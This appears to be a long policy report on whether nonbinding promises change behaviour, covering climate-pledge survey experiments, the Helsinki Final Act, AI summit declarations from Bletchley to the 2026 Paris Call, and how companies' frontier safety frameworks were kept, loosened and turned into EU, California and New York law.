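Historical data can't show what would have happened if a government had not made its promise. Survey experiments can do something similar, but only with imaginary events. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked 2,230 American adults to imagine the near future. Some read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25% within ten years. Others read that it had refused. All learned that the agreement had no penalties for breaking a promise. They then chose between no new laws and laws that would achieve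 the 25% cut but cost the average household $32 a month.

The share of people who chose the cut was 64% without the pledge and 78% with it. Everyone knew there were no penalties, so legal force can't account for the difference. The effect appeared among both Republicans and Democrats. It was largest for policies of moderate cost, because most people accepted cheap measures and rejected very expensive ones regardless of what the government had promised.

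The size of the promise also mattered. A very high target lowered support for useful measures that fell short of it, and a very low one made weak measures look respectable.

A second set of experiments tested the effect of foreign criticism. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz told 2,884 Americans that their government had made the same 25% pledge and had then done nothing, cut emissions by 5%, or cut them by the full 25%. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed.

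| What the government did after pledging a 25% cut | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism substantially hurt a government's public standing only when the government had partly kept its promise. People already disapproved of a government that had done nothing, and complaints had little effect on their view of one that had kept its promise. An apology for partial compliance reduced the damage from 22 percentage points to 8. Telling critics they had no right to interfere, as Moscow used to do in response to complaints under Principle VII, did little to help.

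These results fit rhetorical entrapment quite well, but they come from people who can vote and who had just read about the criticism. A Soviet citizen in 1977 could not vote out the government and might hear of a complaint made in Belgrade only through foreign radio. The effects may also be smaller elsewhere. Schaffer and Umit's *Public support for national vs. international climate change obligations* reports a Swiss experiment in which describing an emissions target as an international obligation improved people's opinion of it only slightly.

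The American scenario has since come true. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 with a much bigger pledge than the one in the experiment, and left again in January 2026. Public support for keeping a promise does little to stop a government that wants to break it.

### When nonbinding promises have mattered

Five conditions seem to have helped, to judge from these cases and studies together with Helsinki:

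1. The wording is definite enough for an outsider to tell whether the government has kept its word.
2. Somebody has a reason of their own to use the promise and can do so without being silenced at once.
3. The government has to account for itself on a fixed date, in front of others.
4. Other governments can offer or withhold something it wants, for as long as the promise has to last.
5. At least some of the people in power find the promise useful.

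The WHO study lists three similar requirements, which other researchers had derived from work on health treaties: incentives that fit the interests of those involved, some mechanism to promote compliance, and well-resourced groups that push for compliance. Those researchers were not thinking about dissidents, so the overlap is reassuring.

| Promise | Definite wording | People able to use it | Fixed review | Lasting leverage | Willing officials | Result |
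|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | In part | In some countries | No | Little | In some countries | Became law after 28 years |
| Final Act, on human rights | In part | Yes, until the arrests | Yes | Some | From 1985 | Probably affected how communist rule ended |
| Budapest Memorandum | Yes, on borders | Governments only | No | Too little | Not in Moscow by 2014 | Broken after nineteen years |
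| Rights texts cited in Charter 08 | In part | Few, and briefly | Yes, at the UN | Very little | Very few | Suppressed |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Yes | Officials and private groups | Until 2016 | Some | Yes | About three quarters kept |

Five cases are a weak test of five conditions, because with that many conditions one can explain almost any result. The table does rule out some simple views. Precise wording was not enough to secure compliance with the Budapest Memorandum, and a scheduled review did not help Liu Xiaobo. The Universal Declaration met the conditions only in part and still became law, although that took decades.

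Willing officials may be the most important of the five conditions. They were present wherever a government changed its conduct soon after a promise, and the Soviet Union first seriously complied with Basket III when such officials took office under Gorbachev. Negotiators have the least influence over this condition. They can decide how precise a text is and when the parties will meet again, though the leaders at the last Nuclear Security Summit, in 2016, did not set a date for another.

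## What governments and companies have promised at the AI summits

At the AI summits held since November 2023, governments have mostly chosen loose wording and set no date for reviewing one another's conduct. Companies made the most definite promises, at the Seoul summit in 2024.

The verbs in a text are a quick guide to what it requires. If a government commits to publishing a report and no report appears, anyone can see that it broke its word. If it "recognises" a danger or "encourages" others to act, it keeps its promise by signing. Principle VII of the Final Act was vague, but the signatories did write that they "will respect" human rights.

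### Bletchley, November 2023

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on a text about the risks of AI. The signatories included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Getting the United States and China to endorse the same text was probably the summit's main achievement.

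*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) deals chiefly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The governments accept that such models could do serious and even catastrophic harm. In the central passage, they "affirm" that developers of these models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and "encourage" them to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Under that wording, a developer could publish nothing and argue that no disclosure was appropriate in its context.

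The governments made modest promises about their own conduct. They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

On the second day a smaller group met without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together on testing. The document is a chair's statement, in which the host summarises a discussion, so the companies did not have to sign anything.

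### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, which produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies.

The Seoul Declaration came from the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The same group had met without China at Bletchley. The leaders affirmed their "common dedication" to international cooperation on AI. In an annex, they said they intended their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier models, to work together.

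Ministers from 27 countries went a little further the next day, agreeing in a statement to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. These would include the point at which a model's capabilities, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons, would be too dangerous without safeguards. The UK government described this as the first such agreement between countries. The statement itself contained no thresholds. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

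The company commitments from the Seoul summit are more specific. The first sixteen companies to make them included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to do the following:

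- assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and at other stages;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one;
- in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold;
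- publish a safety framework covering these points by the next summit, in France.

The last item is the most specific promise in any of the summit texts. It specified what had to be produced, who was responsible and the deadline, which turned out to be 10 February 2025. On that day anyone could look online for a company's framework.

The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is much more dramatic but harder to enforce. Each company sets its own threshold, so a company with a very high threshold can honour the commitment while releasing models that a stricter company would hold back. Outsiders also need the company's test results to know whether a model has crossed the threshold. The companies promised to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, except for sensitive commercial information. The "house gifts" at the Nuclear Security Summits had a similar weakness, since each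 country chose its own commitments.

### The Paris statement and the two refusals

France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, joined the EU and the African Union Commission in endorsing a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its priorities included wider access to AI, less market concentration, good jobs and lower energy use. Safety appeared in a list of desirable qualities, after openness, inclusiveness, transparency and ethics.

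The statement's most specific parts concerned new projects, such as a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. In the passage on safety, governments commended the two earlier summits and said they "note" the companies' voluntary commitments. The companies' safety frameworks were due that week, but the governments did not promise to examine them.

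The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The United States did not explain its refusal as directly, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on the technology.

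The refusals are evidence that governments see some disadvantage in signing nonbinding statements. A government that saw none would sign whatever its allies signed, since even a little goodwill would be worth having. The refusals do not show how large a disadvantage either government expected.

The United States may have refused to sign because it worried about later consequences. European regulators could have cited its signature under a passage on market concentration when they next investigated an American company, which would be rhetorical entrapment. It may also have had a more immediate reason. The administration had just come to power promising to deregulate AI, so signing would have looked inconsistent, and refusing was an easy way to advertise its new policy. In that case, the statement mattered because of what signing would have signalled at the time, and the refusal does not support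 the idea that such statements constrain governments ten years later.

The goodwill may also have been worth very little to the Trump administration. Brezhnev badly wanted his summit, but nobody has suggested that President Trump was eager to please the French hosts. If the government in the earlier hypothetical gained only 1 unit from signing instead of 10, an expected loss of 2 would be enough to make it refuse.

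The British refusal is different because Britain said the text did too little. Its other actions support that explanation. It signed separate documents on cybersecurity and sustainability at the same summit, so it had no general objection to nonbinding texts. Three days after the summit closed, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. British officials may also have wanted to stay close to Washington in February 2025, though the government denied it.

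### New Delhi, February 2026

A year later the same American administration endorsed the fourth summit's New Delhi Declaration, which came out a day after most people expected it. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations that had endorsed it, including China. More endorsements followed, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* puts the total at over 90.

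The participants began their declaration with a Sanskrit principle, "welfare for all, happiness of all", and the belief that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares its benefits (NewsX reprints the full text). They grouped their priorities under seven headings, which the Indian hosts called chakras. These covered access to computing and data, economic growth, trusted AI, science, social inclusion, skills and energy efficiency.

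The governments generally "take note" of specific projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI resources more widely, and describe them as voluntary. They also recognised the importance of voluntary, industry-led security measures. It is hard to see how a signatory could break any of this. At the same summit, several AI companies announced new voluntary undertakings to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in different languages, but neither undertaking concerns severe risks.

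The American signature makes the refusal in Paris easier to interpret. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government then endorsed a declaration on AI with some 90 others. The United States evidently did not object to every nonbinding text, and it seems to have judged this one harmless.

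### The Paris Call, November 2026

French President Emmanuel Macron convened a much smaller group in Paris on 9 November 2026, outside the regular summit series. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations. By the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It listed nine companies, as the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer included. Both lists included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

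Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power.

The wording was still changing when the leaders announced it. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version has the same sentence without "verification".

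The verbs are stronger than in any earlier government declaration. "Commit" or "committed" appears again and again, and the promises fall into several groups:

| Who promises | What they promise | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | To comply strictly with rigorous safety standards | Standards that national authorities have established or recognised |
| All signatories | To publish findings from their evaluations in a standard format | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
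| Developers | To disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | None stated |
| Developers | To support testing by independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Developers | To have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Governments | To give whistleblowers secure, confidential channels | Concerns about systemic risks, "on reasonable grounds" |

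The promise of strict compliance may add the least of these, though it sounds the toughest, because companies already have to obey a country's binding standards and have nothing to comply with if there are none. The shutdown promise is more substantial, though a company cannot shut down a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines. Several signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, release models in this way. The companies acknowledged that people can remove the safeguards from such models, but they promised no particular remedy.

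The signatories also said they were committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. They set no date for it and no shared limit on risk. They did not mention the thresholds that ministers had agreed in Seoul, two and a half years earlier, to develop.

### The texts beside Principle VII

The table scores the texts on the three scales that Abbott and colleagues used for the Final Act, but replaces delegation with checking. The scores are rough judgements. The last column records whether a private person could point to a sentence and show that a signatory had broken it.

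| Text | Legal obligation | Precision | Checking | Could a private person show a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle VII (1975) | None | Low | No court; review meeting in 1977 | Yes, for example someone jailed for their religion |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | None | Low | None | Hardly |
| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement (2024) | None | Low | None | Only that ministers never produced thresholds |
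| Seoul company commitments (2024) | None directly | High on publication, low on thresholds | Companies report on themselves | Yes, if a company published no framework |
| Paris statement (2025) | None | Low | None | No |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | None | Very low | None | No |
| Paris Call (2026) | None | Moderate in places | Some outside testing, no review of signatories | Perhaps, on whistleblowers and publication |

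None of these texts is law. The company commitments come closest to having legal consequences, because consumer-protection law in the United States and elsewhere prohibits companies from deceiving the public. A regulator might argue that a company did so if it advertised a safety promise and then ignored it. That argument would be much harder to make against a government.

Principle VII scores poorly on precision, yet people used it without difficulty. A Baptist in the Soviet Union whose children had been taken away did not need a definition of religious freedom to recognise a violation. The promise concerned how people were treated, so the person mistreated had the evidence. The summit declarations mostly concern the condition of the world, such as whether AI is inclusive or trustworthy, so no particular person can say that a government has wronged them by falling short.

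Whistleblower protection in the Paris Call comes closest to being an exception. If a researcher at a London laboratory had no confidential way to warn of a serious risk, and lost their job after warning of it anyway, they could point to the British prime minister's signature. But the promise comes from governments, and most of the leading developers work mainly in the United States, which has not signed. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could cite only a passage in which developers "recognize the importance" of reporting lines that protect internal researchers.

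Definite wording also seems to reduce the number of governments willing to sign. About 90 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi text, which commits them to almost nothing, while nine countries had signed the Paris Call a day after the meeting. Macron invited only about fifty people to that meeting, including company executives and researchers, and the text remained open to endorsements, so part of the gap reflects who attended and how little time others had had to sign. Still, several large powers knew about the text and chose not to sign, which is better evidence than the refusals of 2025 that governments expect definite wording to have unwelcome consequences for them.

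### Summits without a review

No AI summit text requires a review like the one in Belgrade. Governments have met repeatedly, but each host has chosen a new agenda, as the titles suggest. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley led to the AI Seoul Summit, where leaders gave innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety. France then held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

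New topics brought in new participants, including many poorer countries with good reason to care more about access to AI than about hypothetical catastrophes. But the agenda had no item under which delegates could ask what had become of earlier promises. The only built-in review was the companies' deadline in Paris, which passed at a summit focused on other subjects.

The Paris Call has no follow-up date. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That could be a useful occasion because the G20 includes the United States and China, but agreement there would also require the consent of governments that have so far stayed out.

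On 21 September, seven weeks before the Paris meeting, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission made a more ambitious proposal in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed capability thresholds. Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the supporters. However, most of the demands are addressed to others, and calling for an institution does not commit the leaders to funding it.

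### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to produce an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Governments and others are to discuss it at the Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

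This offers the continuity that the summits lack, and it includes nearly every country. But the Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy and excluded military uses of AI from its work. The panel can report that a risk is growing, but it has no mandate to examine whether a particular government or company kept a promise. The Dialogue is for exchanging experience, and its co-chairs write the summary, so governments don't have to agree on anyone's failings.

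American support for the panel is doubtful. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. About a week later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The two decisions are consistent with a government that objects more to institutions than to declarations, perhaps because an expert body that reports every year can keep raising a subject, whereas a declaration may be forgotten.

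### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, have begun separate talks. They held one official round on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. China might have wanted those controls relaxed in return for its cooperation, so leaving them out simplified the talks but removed an obvious way to link the two issues.

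President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments then announced a regular dialogue, agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents, and planned to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two presidents ended their summit without a formal AI agreement.

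The two governments published slightly different accounts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House expected the next exchange "by November" (also reported in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China said it would happen in November. The lack of a definition of an incident probably matters more than the difference in names.

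By 17 November the exchange had not taken place. Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

If it works, this channel could help more in an emergency than any of the declarations. But private citizens could not use it, because officials would send the alerts to each other and might never make them public. If one government kept quiet about an incident inside a laboratory, even the other government might not find out.

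## What has followed from the AI promises so far

Most of the large American AI companies have kept their promise to publish a safety framework, but several have backed away from their promise to stop if a model became too dangerous. Parts of what companies promised in Seoul are now law in Europe, California and New York. Lawmakers seem to have borrowed more from practices that companies had begun before the summit than from the Seoul text.

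### An audit of the White House promises

The most thorough audit covers the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, four months before Bletchley. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the files that hold a trained model) and report publicly on what their models could do.

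Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered each question for all 16 companies using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored the 480 answers separately. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

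The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A company earned a point only if it had published evidence, so one that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. That probably explains part of the worst result, for securing model weights, on which eleven companies scored zero. (The average for that commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. Only the first figure fits the scores for individual companies.) Other points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined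 the same US government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

The average therefore does not mean that companies kept 53% of their promises, and it is even weaker evidence of whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its existing business practices already fitted the commitments better. They mainly criticize the design of the commitments, because nobody was assigned to monitor the companies and the companies did not have to report what they had done.

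### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The Seoul company commitments set a deadline of 10 February 2025 for each company to publish a safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks these frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which by December 2025 listed them for 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework that covered only AI running on its devices.

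That is the latest full count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a partial one, grading nine leading companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. It found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework.

Four of the twenty signatories, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed three days before the deadline, MLex (2025) reported. Of these four, only Nvidia and Magic have published safety frameworks. None of the three Chinese signatories has done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Chinese companies have nevertheless accepted a set of commitments, drawn up within China's own industry, that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul text.

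Missing the deadline had no visible cost. Mistral was among the companies that signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

The published frameworks are also fairly thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any competitor had already adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have promised much more without inventing anything, even though a young industry could be expected to do badly on criteria drawn from older ones.

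Every company scored below 25% on stating in terms an outsider could check how much risk it would accept. If a company defines its risk threshold with words such as "severe", outsiders cannot tell when a model has crossed it.

### Rewriting the promises

Companies write their own frameworks and can revise them. The Seoul text published by the UK government allows revisions but commits companies to giving their reasons publicly.

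In February 2025 xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. Stelling and colleagues found that by August xAI had dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" notify the authorities. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 pace. The third version of its safety framework refers only to "substantially accelerating" research compared with historical rates. It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. If they are right, both companies fell short of a little-remembered promise made in Seoul.

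Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026, according to the dated list in METR's *Published company policies*. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, and the company published a long explanation of the change. Anthropic therefore met the duty to give reasons, but it gave up much of the substance of the most demanding Seoul clause, which covers holding back dangerous models.

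The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul clause contains no such condition. A promise is not worth much if a company can loosen it whenever it becomes inconvenient, even if the company could reply that it is free to raise its own threshold.

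The companies' reason for not stopping alone deserves more sympathy than the way they drafted their promises. A company that stops alone may lose its position while another laboratory creates the same danger. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and everyone could verify it. Such a pause would work like an arms agreement, which each side observes because the others do.

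### Who keeps watch

The monitoring groups for the Seoul commitments are now METR, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their work. The institute asks seven outside experts to grade companies on 37 indicators. In July 2026 the experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

The grades are opinions. The institute that publishes them campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks, and several of its reviewers share its worries, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Some ratings also depend on what the companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025) rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented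 in November 2025, citing the company's answers to its survey. In 2026 xAI did not answer the survey, and the rating fell to "in progress".

Modest evidence suggests that companies care about the grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of them answered the survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Five answered in 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He is not a neutral source, however, and the leading companies were loosening their pledges over the same period.

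### The parliamentarians and Google DeepMind

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organised the letter. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March without publishing an account of its safety tests. It published a short summary about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. A Google executive said the release was experimental, but by then anyone with a free account could use the model.

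Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. It acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

The letter was right about the delay, but its claim of a breach was weaker. The Seoul promises cover openness, including about the role of outsiders such as governments in assessing risks, but they do not say how soon after a release a company must publish anything. Google's 2023 promise to the White House to report publicly on its models' capabilities and safety fits the complaint better.

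Google insisted that it was keeping the promises, although it could accurately have dismissed them as voluntary. In the spiral model, this response would count as denial.

Google did not admit to a breach, but it released Gemini 3 Pro that November and, in the same month, published a summary of the model and a separate report on how it had applied its safety framework. The letter may have helped, but the EU's legal duties for such models had begun to apply in August, so Google had another reason to be prompt.

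### Letting evaluators in

None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined contained a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. In the autumn of 2026, two companies moved some way towards such a promise.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

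This is much more than anybody promised in Seoul, where a company had only to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all. The Seoul text is hard to credit for it, because more recent events explain the timing better. Earlier in 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had a breach over which OpenAI faces a lawsuit. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that at the end of September both companies signed a new White House pledge that calls for independent audits. The evaluators also work inside the companies by invitation, and no law obliges either company to keep inviting them.

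### What Seoul added

Three of the twelve frameworks existed before the Seoul summit, so the companies that published them were promising to do what they had already done. METR had proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the leaders met.

The other nine companies are better evidence of an effect. They published their policies within ten months of the summit, and by March 2025 METR counted all twelve. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the first ten days of February, just before the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from December, lists the same twelve, so no more companies published in the nine months after March.

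Companies stopped publishing frameworks in February 2025, even though rising capabilities and the approach of European regulation put more pressure on them afterwards. This suggests that those pressures would not have produced the frameworks without the promises. But publication may also have stopped because every large American signatory except IBM had already published, and the remaining companies were mostly small or unwilling.

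Signing made no visible difference in China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, have no published framework, and neither does Z.ai, which did.

Without the Seoul promise, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have behaved much as they did. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft would probably have published their safety frameworks later, when a law required it. The promise therefore probably led half a dozen companies to publish about a year earlier. This effect is real but small, and it is more on whether the documents exist than on what the companies do.

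### From company frameworks to law

The EU's AI Act did not result from the Seoul promises. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*), and EU governments gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that the sixteen companies made their promises.

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that it is unclear what this means in practice. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, supplies the detail. Companies do not have to sign the code, but signing is a recognised way to show that they are meeting their legal duties. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, those duties became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become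 enforceable for older ones a year later.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. The final text of the New York law closely follows California's, and the law is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Seoul company commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and at other stages | Assess risks throughout a model's life and report to the EU's AI Office | Publish the method, and a summary of results on release | Much as in California |
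| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached | Publish how the company defines and assesses its thresholds | Much as in California |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the threshold | Go ahead only if the company judges the risks acceptable | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Publish a safety framework | Give the framework to the AI Office; publish a summary in some cases | Publish the framework and comply with it | Much as in California |
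| Give public reasons for changes | Explain changes to the AI Office | Publish reasons within 30 days | Much as in California |
| No promise to report incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case |
| No penalty | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, and $3 million for repeat violations |

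There is direct evidence of borrowing in the findings at the start of SB 53, where California's legislators wrote that major developers had already adopted published frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently enough. The bill then made the practice compulsory. The resemblance alone could be a coincidence, since any sensible regulator might ask for tests, thresholds and a written plan.

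The AI Act required those preparing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to take international approaches into account. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker explains that the code's "safety and security frameworks" are the companies' existing documents under another name. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the code's safety measures with practices companies already followed.

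California's legislators, however, credited the practice rather than the summit. They had also been working on the idea independently. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, three months before Seoul, would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol. The governor vetoed it that September. So hardening did occur, but mainly of a practice that METR and Anthropic had started in 2023. The summit contributed by spreading that practice to enough companies that legislators could describe it as normal.

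Duties to publish became law almost intact, but the promise to hold back a dangerous model appears only in the EU code, which still lets companies judge their own risks. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with the governor.

The laws also require things that the companies had left out. When the Future of Life Institute asked about notifying governments of serious incidents, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. California now requires it to report such incidents within 15 days. Mistral never published the framework it had promised in Seoul, but it signed the EU code, which requires it to give one to the AI Office if it offers a model powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

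Making a promise enforceable can make it vaguer, though. Under SB 53 a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to replace "will" with "may". xAI made this kind of change in August 2025, a month before the governor signed the bill, but there is no evidence that the bill was the reason. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including xAI, published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although a fuller framework can still contain weaker promises.

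### The safety institutes and the science report

Governments have created institutions as well as signing declarations. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States soon announced its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists a network of bodies from ten countries and the EU as of September 2024. Belfield expected these bodies to test each new generation of frontier models, with regular summits to coordinate the work.

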